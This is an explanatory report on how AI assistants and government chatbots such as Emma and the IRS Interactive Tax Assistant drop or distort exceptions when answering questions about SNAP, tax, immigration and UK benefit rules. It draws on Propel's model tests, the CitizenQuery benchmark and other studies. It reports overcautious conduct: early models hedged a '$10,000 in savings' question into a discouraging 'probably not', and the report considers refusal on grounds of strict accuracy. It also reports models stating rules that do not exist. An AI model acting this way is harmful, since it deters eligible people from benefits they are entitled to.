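# Simplicity and exceptions in AI answers to questions about rules

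## Why a question about a rule can have no short true answer

People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini many questions they would once have asked a government office or a lawyer, for example whether a tax applies to them, whether a visa lets them work, or whether they qualify for a benefit. The answers to these rule-based questions come from applying a written rule to the facts of the person asking. Most such rules have exceptions, which change the result for some of the people the rule would otherwise cover. A one-sentence answer usually leaves out the exceptions, and an answer that includes them all can run to pages.

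A question about food assistance in the United States shows the difficulty: "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I be eligible for SNAP?" SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (formerly food stamps), helps people on low incomes buy food. It reached an average of 42.4 million people a month in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026). Propel, a company that builds software for people on SNAP, put the question to 44 AI models in *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*. Propel chose it because people actually ask it. Often they have just lost a job, have some savings, and are deciding whether applying is worth the trouble.

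### The asset limit, and the states that drop it

Federal law tests both a household's income and its assets. *SNAP* (2026), a memorandum from the US Department of Agriculture to state agencies, gives the asset limit from October 2026 to September 2027 as $3,000, or $4,750 if at least one member is 60 or older or disabled. Cash, bank balances, stocks and bonds count towards the limit, but the family home, household goods and pension savings do not. Under these rules, a household with $10,000 in the bank is over the limit, so the answer is no.

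In most states, though, the answer is yes, because of an option called broad-based categorical eligibility. Households in which everyone receives certain other benefits, such as cash welfare from the federal block grant known as TANF, skip SNAP's own income and asset tests, on the reasoning that another programme has already checked their means. The regulations extend this treatment to households that receive, or are merely authorised to receive, a non-cash benefit paid for with TANF money, which can be as small as a leaflet. USDA's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2026), a chart of state policies, lists a brochure on domestic violence in Minnesota and a reference to a pregnancy prevention hotline on Delaware's application form. The state decides who qualifies for the non-cash benefit, and if it sets no asset limit for that benefit, it in effect has none for SNAP. It can also raise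 the limit on gross income from 130% of the federal poverty level to as much as 200%. The household's income must still be low enough to produce a SNAP benefit above zero, and the household must still meet other rules, such as those on work and immigration status.

The USDA chart for June 2026 shows 12 states that still apply a limit. Propel counted 13 in September 2025; the difference is Alaska, which now has no limit. Five of the 12 use the option but keep a limit of their own: Idaho, Indiana and Texas at $5,000, Arkansas at $5,500 (for twelve months, after which the federal limits return), and Nebraska at $25,000 in liquid assets. The other seven do not use the option, so they apply the federal limits: Kansas, Mississippi, Missouri, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming. Assets of $10,000 are over the limit in 11 of the 12 states, all except Nebraska.

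The count is dated because it changes. The Indiana General Assembly (2026) ended the state's use of the option from 1 July. Indiana still has a limit, but it fell from $5,000 to the federal figures. *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility for SNAP*, a commercial guide (Paluzzi, 2026), reports that USDA's chart had shrunk from 46 jurisdictions to 44 by 18 November. Indiana is one of the two that left. If the other had no limit before, the number of limit states is back to 13.

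On 10 November 2026 USDA proposed a much larger change, which would limit the TANF route to households that actually receive TANF assistance, such as cash or vouchers for basic needs. A leaflet would no longer count. The proposal is not in force, and the public can comment until 10 December. USDA estimates that 6.3 million people would lose SNAP (Gore, *USDA proposal would cut SNAP for 6.3 million more Americans*, 2026). Critics of the current option object that it lets states adjust SNAP's income and asset limits (NPR, *A proposed rule to cut 6 million people off SNAP*, 2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities defends the option in *SNAP’s “Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility” Supports Working Families*, arguing that it helps low-income workers, encourages saving and lowers administrative costs. A final rule along the proposed lines would change the usual answer for the person with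 $10,000 from yes to no.

So "no" is wrong for most people in the District of Columbia and 39 states, including Nebraska, and "yes" is wrong for most people in the other 11 states. Read very literally, "can I be eligible" deserves a yes everywhere, because eligibility is possible somewhere, but people in Texas wouldn't read it that way. Propel's suggested short answer, "maybe, it depends on your state," is accurate, but it doesn't tell the asker whether she can be eligible unless she also learns which group her state is in.

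The example also shows that the default answer, the one that holds when no exception applies, may not be the rule that comes first in the statute. Federal law sets a limit on savings and lets states depart from it. In practice, most states do not count savings, and only a dozen apply the limit. An assistant that starts from the federal text will present the unusual case as the normal one.

### Three reasons for saying "it depends"

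"It depends" can mean that the assistant lacks a fact about the asker, that the law has no settled answer, or that the assistant is unsure what the law is. The asker needs something different in each case.

The simplest reason is that the question leaves out a fact the answer depends on. The third part of Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, a series on testing AI models, has a pair of questions about someone who lost a job two months ago and has $10,000 in a bank account. The only difference is that one person lives in Texas and the other in California. Propel's expected answer is no for Texas and yes for California. An assistant that hasn't been told the state can't determine which answer is right, however much information about SNAP it has. It can attach a condition, a clause that says for whom the answer holds or fails, such as "unless you live in Texas". The asker knows where she lives,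 so she can work out which answer applies to her.

Where the law is unsettled, adding a condition to the answer doesn't help, because no fact about the asker decides the matter. Suppose she asks whether her savings will count against her next autumn. Even an expert SNAP lawyer could not tell her, since USDA has not decided whether to make its proposal final. Some rules already enacted have a similar gap. The Congressional Research Service cautions that its account of the work and immigration rules in the July 2025 budget law is subject to further detail from the agency. The answer should say that the point is open and, if possible, what would settle it. One sentence can do this: "USDA has proposed ending the policy that lets most states ignore savings, but the change is not in force."

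The remaining case is a settled rule that the model may have wrong. The first part of Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, written around February 2025, gives the federal SNAP limits as $2,750 and $4,250. By September of that year they were $3,000 and $4,500, and the higher one has since risen to $4,750. A model trained on older pages could give an outdated limit or say that Alaska still has one. The assistant should say how confident it is and which claim it is unsure of: "I believe Alaska no longer has a limit, but this changed recently, so check with the state agency." If it can search the web, it should look up the rule instead, though a search won't show which state the asker lives in.

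If an assistant answers "you may not be eligible" in all of these situations, a reader in Ohio cannot tell whether to supply a fact, wait for a decision in Washington or check a website. She needs to do none of these, because Ohio has no asset limit for SNAP applicants under the option.

### Conditions, hedges and disclaimers

An answer's wording can express doubt in several ways, which are easiest to compare by rewriting the same answer. The first version, "Your $10,000 won't stop you getting SNAP," expresses no doubt.

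With a condition, the answer becomes "Your $10,000 won't stop you getting SNAP, unless you live in Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Mississippi, Missouri, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas, Utah or Wyoming." Readers can then tell whether it applies to them.

A hedge weakens a claim without saying when it fails. Adding one to the answer gives "Your $10,000 usually won't stop you getting SNAP," which is true. But neither the Texan nor the Californian can tell from "usually" whether she is an exception, so the Californian ends up less sure than she should be and the Texan more hopeful.

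A disclaimer is a general warning about an answer or its source. With one added, the answer becomes "Your $10,000 won't stop you getting SNAP. AI can make mistakes, so check important information." The claim is as strong as before and still false for the Texan. The warning doesn't mention savings or Texas and could be added to an answer on any subject.

Some phrases, such as "depending on your circumstances" and "unless an exception applies", look like conditions but work as hedges, because they name no fact that the asker could check. A fair test is whether the asker could tell from the clause alone whether it applies to her.

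Hedges are useful for reporting the model's own doubt about a specific point, but they can mislead when they replace a condition that the assistant could have given. Propel quotes an answer from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model: "Having $10,000 in the bank may make you ineligible for SNAP". The answer is defensible as worded, but Propel calls it substantively harmful because an ordinary reader would conclude that applying is probably a waste of time. At the time, that conclusion was wrong for most people in 37 states and Washington, D.C.

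### Five ways to respond

An assistant that does not know where the asker lives has roughly five choices.

| Response | What it looks like for the SNAP question |
|---|---|
| Default answer | "Yes. Your savings won't count against you; what matters is your income." |
| Default with selected exceptions | "Probably yes, if your income is low enough. Most states ignore savings, but $10,000 is over the limit in these 11: …" |
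| Full list | The answer above, plus every other provision that could change the result |
| Branching answer | "In these 11 states, no, $10,000 is over the limit: … In Nebraska the limit is $25,000, so you are under it. In other states, savings don't count for most people." |
| Clarifying question | "Which state do you live in?" |

A full list of exceptions would have to cover the lower limit that returns in Arkansas after a year, and the Texas rule that counts the value of a car above $22,000. Because the asker wrote "eligible" and not "under the asset limit", it would also have to cover strikers, most college students between 18 and 50, many noncitizens, people who live in institutions, and adults who can receive only three months of benefits in three years unless they work or train. Many of these exceptions have their own exceptions. For example, a student who works 20 hours a week can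 qualify. The "no" for Texas has an exception too, because a federal tax refund does not count as an asset for twelve months. A Texan with $10,000 in the bank, $6,000 of it from this spring's refund, has $4,000 in countable savings and is under the state's $5,000 limit.

An answer can omit much of this without loss, but which parts depends on what the asker has already said. For example, the higher federal limit for households with an older or disabled member matters a great deal to someone with $4,000, who is over the lower limit but under the higher one. It makes no difference to someone with $10,000, who is over both, so mentioning it would lengthen the answer without helping them.

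A clarifying question is appealing here because a single fact settles most of the matter. But it makes the asker wait another turn, and many rules depend on several facts. A branching answer avoids the delay by giving the result for every case at once, but it shows each reader some branches that don't apply to her.

The table leaves out refusal because it is not an answer, though strict accuracy can seem to favour it. Propel observes that a very literal model might decline to answer because it lacks the asker's details, or even because federal regulations allow only state staff to determine eligibility. Propel holds that accuracy has to be balanced against information that helps people find their way through SNAP.

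### Two errors that pull against each other

An assistant can leave out an exception that matters, as when the Texan reads the default answer, applies, and is denied. It can also confuse or deter someone by including an exception that doesn't affect her. The Californian reads about asset limits, thinks of her $10,000, and never applies. Each added exception makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Because the two errors harm different people, an answer that looks cautious to one reader can harm another.

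The errors also differ in how much harm they do. The Texan wastes some hours and is disappointed. The Californian, if she lives alone and has no income, could lose up to $306 a month, the current maximum for one person. The wrong "no" is therefore usually the worse mistake for SNAP savings, but this isn't true of every rule, or even every SNAP question. Someone already on SNAP who starts a job may have to report the new income at once or only at the next scheduled report, depending on the state and the case. If she is wrongly told that she can wait, she may owe money back. Which exceptions belong in an answer therefore depends on how many askers each one covers and how much a mistake in either direction would harm them.

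## How official guidance tools lose exceptions

US federal agencies began answering questions about rules automatically before today's AI assistants existed. Agency staff write and approve the answers in advance, but the answers still leave out exceptions. *Automated Agencies*, by the law professors Blank and Osofsky, describes how this happens. They did much of the work for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. They surveyed the tools of every federal agency, studied two in detail, and held ten interviews with officials in autumn 2021.

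The first of the two tools is Emma, the chatbot of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which handles applications for green cards and citizenship. Emma matches a typed question to a topic and displays the prepared text for that topic, often with a web page. By 2020 it had responded to more than 35 million questions. The second tool, the Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), gets about two and a half million visits in a typical year. Users pick one of about 55 topics and click through fixed questions until they reach a screen headed "Answers".

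### Simplexity

Blank and Osofsky (2025) call this problem simplexity. In *Simplexity*, a chapter of their later book, they define it as the government explaining the law clearly and simply without pointing out its complexity or changing the law to reduce it. Writing "your savings don't count" on a federal website about SNAP would be simplexity today, because the program's asset limit still applies in Texas. If Congress abolished the limit, the rule itself would be simple and the sentence would be accurate.

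It takes three forms. In the first, an agency presents contested law as clear, as in the MBA case below. In the second, it adds a gloss, meaning its own explanation or reading of the law. Emma's text on visas for fiancés of US citizens comes close to this. It gives the purpose of these visas as speeding up the immigration process, but a federal appeals court described the purpose as letting people enter temporarily while they wait for permanent visas, which can take months or years. The visas bring couples together sooner but don't shorten the whole process. Blank and Osofsky consider this simplification fairly harmless.

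The agency may also leave out exceptions and requirements. The tax tool treats the cost of artificial teeth as deductible and omits the limits on cosmetic work. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025), a law professor's reply to the book, discusses an error in the other direction. When a chronically ill taxpayer asks about the cost of a home health aide, the tool's answer is that she can't deduct it. That is right for most people who pay for household help but arguably wrong for her. Blank and Osofsky suspect that the IRS chose answers that are correct for most taxpayers and accepted that they would be wrong for some.

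### Why agencies write short answers

The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies' writing for the public to be "clear, concise, [and] well-organized". Blank and Osofsky suggest that officials' own view of their readers may matter even more. One official told them that "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content", so the agency gave a "super concise" answer with a link to the details. Another official supported this view with usability tests in which users read an answer and then asked a question it had already answered. These tests are good evidence that people miss things in long answers, but they don't show that short answers are better for people whose exception has been cut.

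Agencies are also short of staff. In 2021, IRS representatives answered only 11% of calls, and the printed guidance people could read instead can run to hundreds of pages.

The way agencies judge their tools makes missing exceptions hard to notice. They survey users about their experience and try to reduce the share of questions that get an "I don't know". USCIS put Emma's success rate in English at 93% in 2020. But a user whose exception is missing from a clear answer usually can't tell, so she has no reason to complain. One official said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had approved all of it. On this view, the worst error a tool can make is to show approved text on the wrong topic.

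### The eight-month trip

Blank and Osofsky imagine a permanent resident who wants to care for a sick relative abroad. She asks Emma, "Can permanent residents leave the United States for eight months?" Emma answers that permanent residents are free to travel, and that a trip of less than a year "usually does not affect your permanent resident status". It adds that she could lose that status if officials find she did not intend to make the United States her permanent home. She does intend to, so she concludes that the trip is safe.

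The trip may be safe for her green card but still disrupt her path to citizenship. To naturalise, she must normally have lived in the country continuously for five years as a permanent resident. Under the regulations, an absence of between six months and a year breaks that continuity unless she can satisfy the agency that it did not. Her eight-month trip is under the one-year mark in Emma's answer, but it is long enough for this rule to apply.

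USCIS did have the warning on its website. A user could find it by following a link about a different requirement, physical presence, and then reading the page that opened underneath Emma's next answer. It was also on the first page Emma opened, but inside a tab headed "What if my trip abroad will last longer than 1 year?", which someone planning an eight-month trip would have little reason to open.

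One condition would have fixed the answer: "If you plan to apply for citizenship, a trip of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence you need." Without it, the answer harms only residents who hope to naturalise. Emma omitted a separate rule that applies to the same trip, not an exception to the rule on keeping a green card, so checking the green card rule for missing exceptions would not have caught the problem.

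The same text can also be too discouraging. During the pandemic, some permanent residents were stuck abroad for more than a year. One who asked Emma would infer from the one-year figure that her status was in danger, and might not try to return. But a spokesman for the border agency said officers were deciding case by case and taking the travel restrictions into account.

### The MBA

In the next case, a car salesman is considering an MBA so he can move into management at his dealership. He uses the tax tool to check whether the cost would be deductible. One of the tool's questions is whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade or business. He answers no, because the dealership doesn't require its managers to have one. After a few more questions, the tool's answer is that the expense is deductible.

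Courts have split on whether MBA tuition is deductible. The IRS has often challenged the deduction, winning in cases decided in 1983 and 1988 and losing in 1977 and 2005. Blank and Osofsky fault the tool for giving a firm answer after a handful of yes-or-no questions, none of them about why the salesman wanted the degree. An IRS publication that Cauble quotes rules out deductions for courses that will qualify the student for a new trade or business. Few salesmen could answer the legal question of whether moving from selling cars to managing a dealership counts as a new trade.

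Cauble also points to a more basic problem. In the book's version of the case, the asker has just started a job at a large company. The tool again answers that the cost is deductible, but further down is the sentence "employee educational expenses are no longer deductible", a result of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017. That sentence reverses the answer for any employee, including the car salesman if he is on the dealership's payroll. The split between the courts still matters to someone who is self-employed.

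So the answer included the decisive condition, but where an employee could easily miss it. If the tool had asked whether the user was an employee or self-employed, it could have given employees a plain no. The error hurts people who enrol because they think the deduction makes the degree affordable. They can't undo that decision when the IRS disallows the deduction.

### The swimming scholarship

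A university offers a high school swimmer an athletic scholarship. According to the offer letter, she must be eligible to compete to receive it, which includes meeting fitness and health requirements, and she may have to attend fundraising and promotional events. Her parents use the tax tool to check whether the scholarship is taxable. The tool's key question is how much of it was payment for services she had to perform as a condition of receiving it. Thinking of the swim meets and fundraisers, they choose "All", and the tool's answer is that the scholarship is taxable.

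Yet a 1977 IRS ruling allows an athletic scholarship to be tax-free, as long as the university does not cancel it when the student can't take part, for example because of an injury. The tool had no question about cancellation. The question it did have depends on the legal meaning of "services", which the parents could not be expected to know. Cauble finds that several of the tool's questions look like everyday questions but call for legal analysis.

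Blank and Osofsky are right to say only that the tool's answer may be wrong. The letter's health requirement could mean that an injury would end the scholarship, and then the ruling might not help the daughter. The tool doesn't ask, "Would the university cancel the scholarship if your daughter were injured and couldn't swim?" If it did, her parents might have to check with the university, but they would know what to ask. Without that question, a family whose scholarship is exempt may report it as income and pay tax it doesn't owe.

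### Who bears the loss

The tax tool's answers do not bind the IRS. Courts look to statutes, regulations and earlier decisions, and have held that an unclear or inaccurate IRS publication does not help the taxpayer. If the IRS audits the salesman, he owes the tax with interest and may also owe a penalty for negligence. He could argue that he had a "reasonable basis" for the deduction, but only sources on a fixed list count towards that defence, and the list doesn't include the tool. Cauble describes another defence, reasonable cause and good faith, for which reliance on informal guidance can be one factor. But the Tax Court rejected that argument from a lawyer who claimed to have relied on the instructions for a tax form.

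An audit can reveal an error in the taxpayer's favour, but errors against the taxpayer tend to stay hidden because the IRS has no reason to challenge a family for reporting too much income. Cauble notes that if the swimmer's family discovers the error years later, their reliance on the tool won't get them extra time to amend the return.

People with advisers can avoid much of this. A lawyer can read the 1977 ruling, or write an opinion that protects a client from some penalties. A taxpayer can also pay the IRS for a letter ruling on a planned transaction, and can generally rely on it if they disclosed all the relevant facts. People without advisers are likely to treat the tool's answer as the law. Blank and Osofsky conclude that those who use the tool as their "first and last stop" are harmed most.

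They base this on how the law works, and did not interview users. Cauble adds figures that give it some support. In a 2021 survey, taxpayers with lower incomes were more likely to say they trusted the IRS to help them understand their obligations. One study estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. For the 2017 tax year, the IRS audited 1% of returns claiming the earned income tax credit, which goes to low-paid workers, compared with 0.3% of other returns. These figures suggest whose returns the IRS would be more likely to correct after an over-generous answer, though none of them measures the harm that tools cause. Paying for help doesn't fully protect taxpayers either. When Cauble asked 143 professional tax preparers which sources they would use for a client's question, 85 named informal IRS guidance or the IRS website.

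Some of the officials whom Blank and Osofsky interviewed doubted that users relied on the tools at all, since the tools only repeated general information from the website. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the tools' millions of users and the agencies' own advertising. In December 2021, the IRS told taxpayers on Twitter that its tool "has answers".

### What the authors would change, and two replies

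Blank and Osofsky do not want agencies to withdraw these tools. The tools are quick and inexpensive, and they give the same answer to everyone who enters the same facts, which IRS phone staff did not always do. Plain answers help people act, for example by filing a return or applying for a green card, and they show how the agency reads the law. One alternative, simplifying the law itself, would make it easier to explain but worse at directing benefits to the right people.

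They recommend that agencies:

- tell users when the law is unsettled or conflicts with the tool's answer, with links to the sources;
- put dates on answers and keep a public archive of changes;
- publish the whole decision tree behind a tool like the tax assistant;
- let users download a record of the exchange and reach a human when the tool can't answer;
- have outside experts review the tools.

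They would also make the agency bear some of the loss. Where a tool gives every user the same text, as Emma does, users who reasonably relied on that text could hold the agency to it. Tailored answers like the tax tool's would not bind the agency, partly because people could enter false facts to get the result they wanted. Users who reasonably relied on either kind of answer would have a defence against penalties.

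ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) makes 20 recommendations based on a study. It recommends that agencies be open about the limits of their advice when the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts, and that they provide dated records and access to a person. Its recommendations on reliance are more cautious. Agencies should "consider whether" good-faith reliance ought to be a defence against penalties, and tell users what they decide. It does not recommend that agencies be bound by the guidance their tools give.

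Many of these measures would not have corrected the answers in the three cases. A notice of unsettled law would help a self-employed person considering an MBA. But the swimmer's parents would not have learned about injuries from a warning that the answer doesn't bind the IRS, or from a published decision tree, because the tree had no question about them. Holding USCIS to Emma's text would not have protected the traveller's citizenship application, because the text was about keeping a green card. Expert review looks more promising, provided the reviewers test unusual cases as well as checking that each sentence is correct.

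Cauble supports publishing the decision trees and has survey evidence that the format matters. In one scenario, a man with breathing difficulties leaves a smoky city on his doctor's advice and wonders whether he can deduct the travel. An IRS publication rules out deducting trips for the general improvement of health, even on a doctor's advice. The tool shows that wording only to users who have already answered that the trip was primarily for medical care. Of the 176 people who read the publication, 77% concluded that he could not deduct the cost, compared with 53% of the 174 who worked through the tool's questions. The law on his case is uncertain, so the survey results don't establish which group was closer to the truth. Cauble found that in other scenarios the extra detail was irrelevant, but readers could mistake it for something that applied to them.

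In discussing whether taxpayers can rely on the tax tool's answers, Cauble questions how tailored those answers are. The IRS writes every question and every possible answer, so it can foresee each result, which makes the tool closer to "unilateral guidance in disguise". Even so, Cauble thinks it would probably be untenable to let people pay less tax than they owe because of a tool's misleading answer. Small improvements could fix some faults, but exceptional cases are harder to handle, and some need a person.

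In *Democratizing to Protect Against Government "Slop"*, the tax scholar Wallace describes once thinking that a simpler tax code and a properly funded IRS were the better remedies. Since then the code has become more complex and the IRS has lost much of its new funding. Wallace now expects agencies to adopt generative AI, which composes its own answers, and warns of "slop" if they do so without controls. Wallace would rather give the technology to trained staff, who already work from a published manual, and have them deal with the public. That would be expensive. In one IRS division, training 100 new revenue agents takes 18 experienced agents away from their cases for two years.

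### What the agencies use now

In *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) report research from 2019 through 2023 on tools that predate today's language models. Officials told them that the tools used AI at most to interpret questions, never to write answers. The three cases therefore show what can happen when people prepare short answers to complicated rules. A language model could generate a question about an injury clause that no one had programmed into it, but an agency could not approve each of its answers in advance.

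The older designs are still in use. In the 2026 filing season, the IRS was sending taxpayers to the Interactive Tax Assistant, which, according to an IRS newsletter, works by asking them questions. USCIS's *Meet Emma, Our Virtual Assistant* presented the chatbot in May 2025. Nepyork's *USCIS Encourages Use of Existing Live Chat Feature with Virtual Assistant Emma* reports that Emma can now connect users to staff on weekdays when it can't answer. That wouldn't help the woman planning the eight-month trip, because she got an answer and had no reason to ask for a person.

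The IRS has a separate chatbot for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes the chatbot's responses as preprogrammed. The auditors found that the IRS had never assessed the accuracy of its chat applications for these taxpayers, and they identified 29 chatbot responses that gave too little information. The IRS agreed with all nine of their recommendations. Bramwell's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (2026) reports that the IRS also said its chat programme serves millions of taxpayers a year and needs better performance measures.

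Taxpayers also have fewer people to turn to for help. The IRS lost 27% of its workforce during 2025, and its taxpayer services division lost 21%, according to Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS*. Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who reports to Congress on taxpayers' problems with the IRS, judged that the 2026 filing season had mostly gone better than expected. But she said those who needed help from the IRS "often struggled to get it" (Bramwell, 2026, *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*).

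## What language models do with exceptions

Unlike Emma and the tax tool, a language model writes each answer when the question arrives. Nobody decides in advance which exceptions an answer will include, and two models' answers to the same question can include different ones. Companies also replace their models every few months, so a test result means little without the dates of the models tested.

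### From "probably not" to "it depends on your state"

In August and September 2025, Propel put its SNAP question about the $10,000 to 44 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of them released in the previous 18 months. Propel gave every model the same wording and set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, and at zero, repeated runs give nearly the same answer.

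Models from early 2024, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, tended to answer that SNAP has asset limits and that the person was probably not eligible. Many of these answers ended with advice to call the local office. The mid-2024 models, among which Propel includes GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mentioned that some states had dropped the asset test, but their answers were vague and sometimes gave old dollar limits. The best answers came from five models released in 2025: GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They answered that eligibility depends on the state and named the 13 states that had a limit at the time. Some added that $10,000 is under Nebraska's limit.

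GPT-5's answer is far more useful than GPT-3.5's, but it overstates the case in the other direction. After explaining that 37 states and Washington, D.C. had eliminated asset limits, it continued, "In these states, your $10,000 is irrelevant - only your income matters." Propel itself says only that these states have no limit for most applicants. Federal regulations don't let states lift the limit for some households, such as those with a member disqualified for an intentional programme violation. These households face the federal limit even in California.

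Leaving out that exception probably does little harm, because it covers few of the people who ask, and those few likely know they were disqualified. Saying "Only your income matters" is a worse mistake, because a college student or a noncitizen with no income can still be turned down. Many more people are in those two groups, and one more sentence would have warned them: "Separate rules apply if you are a student or not a US citizen."

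Propel tested one question in one wording, so its results can't show whether the same models would do as well on a question about students or cars. Chatbots also answer at a higher temperature than in Propel's tests, and often with a web search. Claude Opus 4.1 ran the tests, analysed the answers and checked the results, although it was also one of the models tested and scored among the best. The answers Propel quotes show the overall shift clearly enough, but finer comparisons between the top models are less reliable.

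### One answer for four nations

Many rules in the United Kingdom differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, just as SNAP rules differ between US states. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a late 2026 report by a British fact-checking charity, describes ten weeks of tests on leading chatbots. The charity's staff asked the same 22 questions every day and assessed the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, but where the four nations had different rules, several models presented the rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

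A larger British test found a similar error. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the UK government's website. They had a language model write 22,066 questions in the voices of invented residents, with short answers based only on those pages. They tested 11 models, most on 7,355 of the questions and four OpenAI models on 500. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, released at the end of 2025.

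The Open Data Institute, the British non-profit behind the project, published some of the wrong answers. Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, which has its own Best Start Grant instead. The paper's prompt template includes the asker's region, so the model probably had the one fact it needed to apply the exception.

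The same model told a small charity to follow the standard deadline for Self Assessment, the UK's system for filing personal and some other tax returns. The right return and deadline depend on the charity's legal form, which the question didn't include. The model could have solved this by asking for the legal form or by listing the deadline for each one.

Other answers contained restrictions that don't exist. Guardian's Allowance is a payment for people raising a child whose parents have died. The answer from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, wrongly excluded anyone receiving other benefits for the child. The answer from Llama 3.1 8B listed a court order as essential for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Someone who believed the first answer might never claim the allowance. The second could lead a parent to go to court unnecessarily. A test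 that checks only for missing exceptions would pass both answers.

### Long answers with gaps

The models almost never declined to answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, they refused or admitted to not knowing on between zero and 1.4% of questions. Their answers were also long, with an average of between 5 and 17 more separate claims than the reference answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the longest answers, and Majithia and colleagues found tables, repetition and loosely related information in them.

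So lack of room was rarely the reason an answer left out an exception. An answer to the charity could have dropped several of its other claims to make room for a question about legal form. However, the reference answers average about 500 characters, and a claim counts as supported only if the reference contains it, so some of the extra claims may be true exceptions that the reference omits.

Researchers added three worked examples, each a question with a suitable answer, to the prompt and ran the 11 models again. Six of them then made fewer claims. The Open Data Institute's press release went further, saying that models' factual accuracy dropped when researchers forced them to be more concise. If that were generally true, anyone asking for a short answer about a rule would have to accept more errors.

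| Model | Extra claims, without → with examples | Score, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16.6 → 15.9 | 0.873 → 0.863 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.4 → 4.8 | 0.815 → 0.803 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.8 → 10.2 | 0.797 → 0.754 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4 → 5.0 | 0.842 → 0.797 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.847 → 0.840 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 14.2 → 12.5 | 0.810 → 0.820 |

The score runs from 0 to 1. Five of the six models scored lower with the examples, by between 0.006 and 0.045, and ChatGPT 5.2 scored slightly higher. The other five models made more claims with the examples. Four of them scored higher and o3 scored lower, according to the tables, though the paper's discussion names ChatGPT 5.2 as the model that made more claims and scored lower.

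Length and score therefore moved in the same direction for nine of the 11 models. The two may be connected, but the examples could also have changed many other aspects of the answers, such as which topics they covered. For the OpenAI models tested on only 500 questions, changes of about 0.01 could easily be chance. The score also combines correctness with coverage, so an answer can score lower because it left out something in the reference, even if it contains nothing false.

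Majithia and colleagues call the relation between length and score "indeterminate". On a second page, the Open Data Institute stays closer to the data, writing that AI made to say less "sometimes gets more things wrong". Even with the examples, every model averaged at least 4.8 more claims than the reference, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to exceptions in an answer of two or three sentences.

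### When the model has the text

A model that answers from memory may leave out an exception because it never learned it. That explanation is weaker when the system works from the official guidance. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, draws only on guidance published on GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots over 18 months, in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas.

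Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90% in the latest, which the agency published in March 2026. The agency credits the improvement to its data scientists and better underlying models. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance. Answers that failed had often addressed only part of the question. The agency says Chat does better on government questions than widely used consumer assistants.

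During the web pilot, some users got no answer because of how they had phrased their questions, so the developers let Chat ask clarifying questions about ambiguous ones. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, and most of the rest get none.

In the partial answers, Chat may have found the right page and used only some of it. Or the exception may have been on a page it didn't retrieve, as with Emma, where the warning about citizenship was under a different topic. The published figures don't separate these two causes. The government has meanwhile gone ahead with the rollout, which began with the GOV.UK app. The Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025), a guidance page updated in 2026, lists Chat as part of the app. The agency also planned to start testing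 ways to offer Chat across the GOV.UK website later in 2026.

Summaries make a cleaner test, because the model has the whole text in its prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of research abstracts and articles from ten models. They tested the older models from January 2024 and the newer ones in March 2025. They checked whether each summary's conclusion was broader than the original in any of three ways: it dropped a quantity, so that a finding about some patients became one about patients in general; it changed the past tense to the present; or it turned a finding into a recommendation.

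One of the abstracts reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo. A phrase like "through 26 weeks" limits a finding much as "unless you live in Texas" limits an answer about SNAP.

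Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion by this measure. When asked simply to summarise them, Llama 3.3 70B produced 89 summaries with broad conclusions, ChatGPT-4o 65, DeepSeek 46, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31. The differences from the original abstracts were not statistically significant for the two Claude models. The researchers also compared three of the systems' summaries of full articles with summaries medical experts had written for a journal's readers. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

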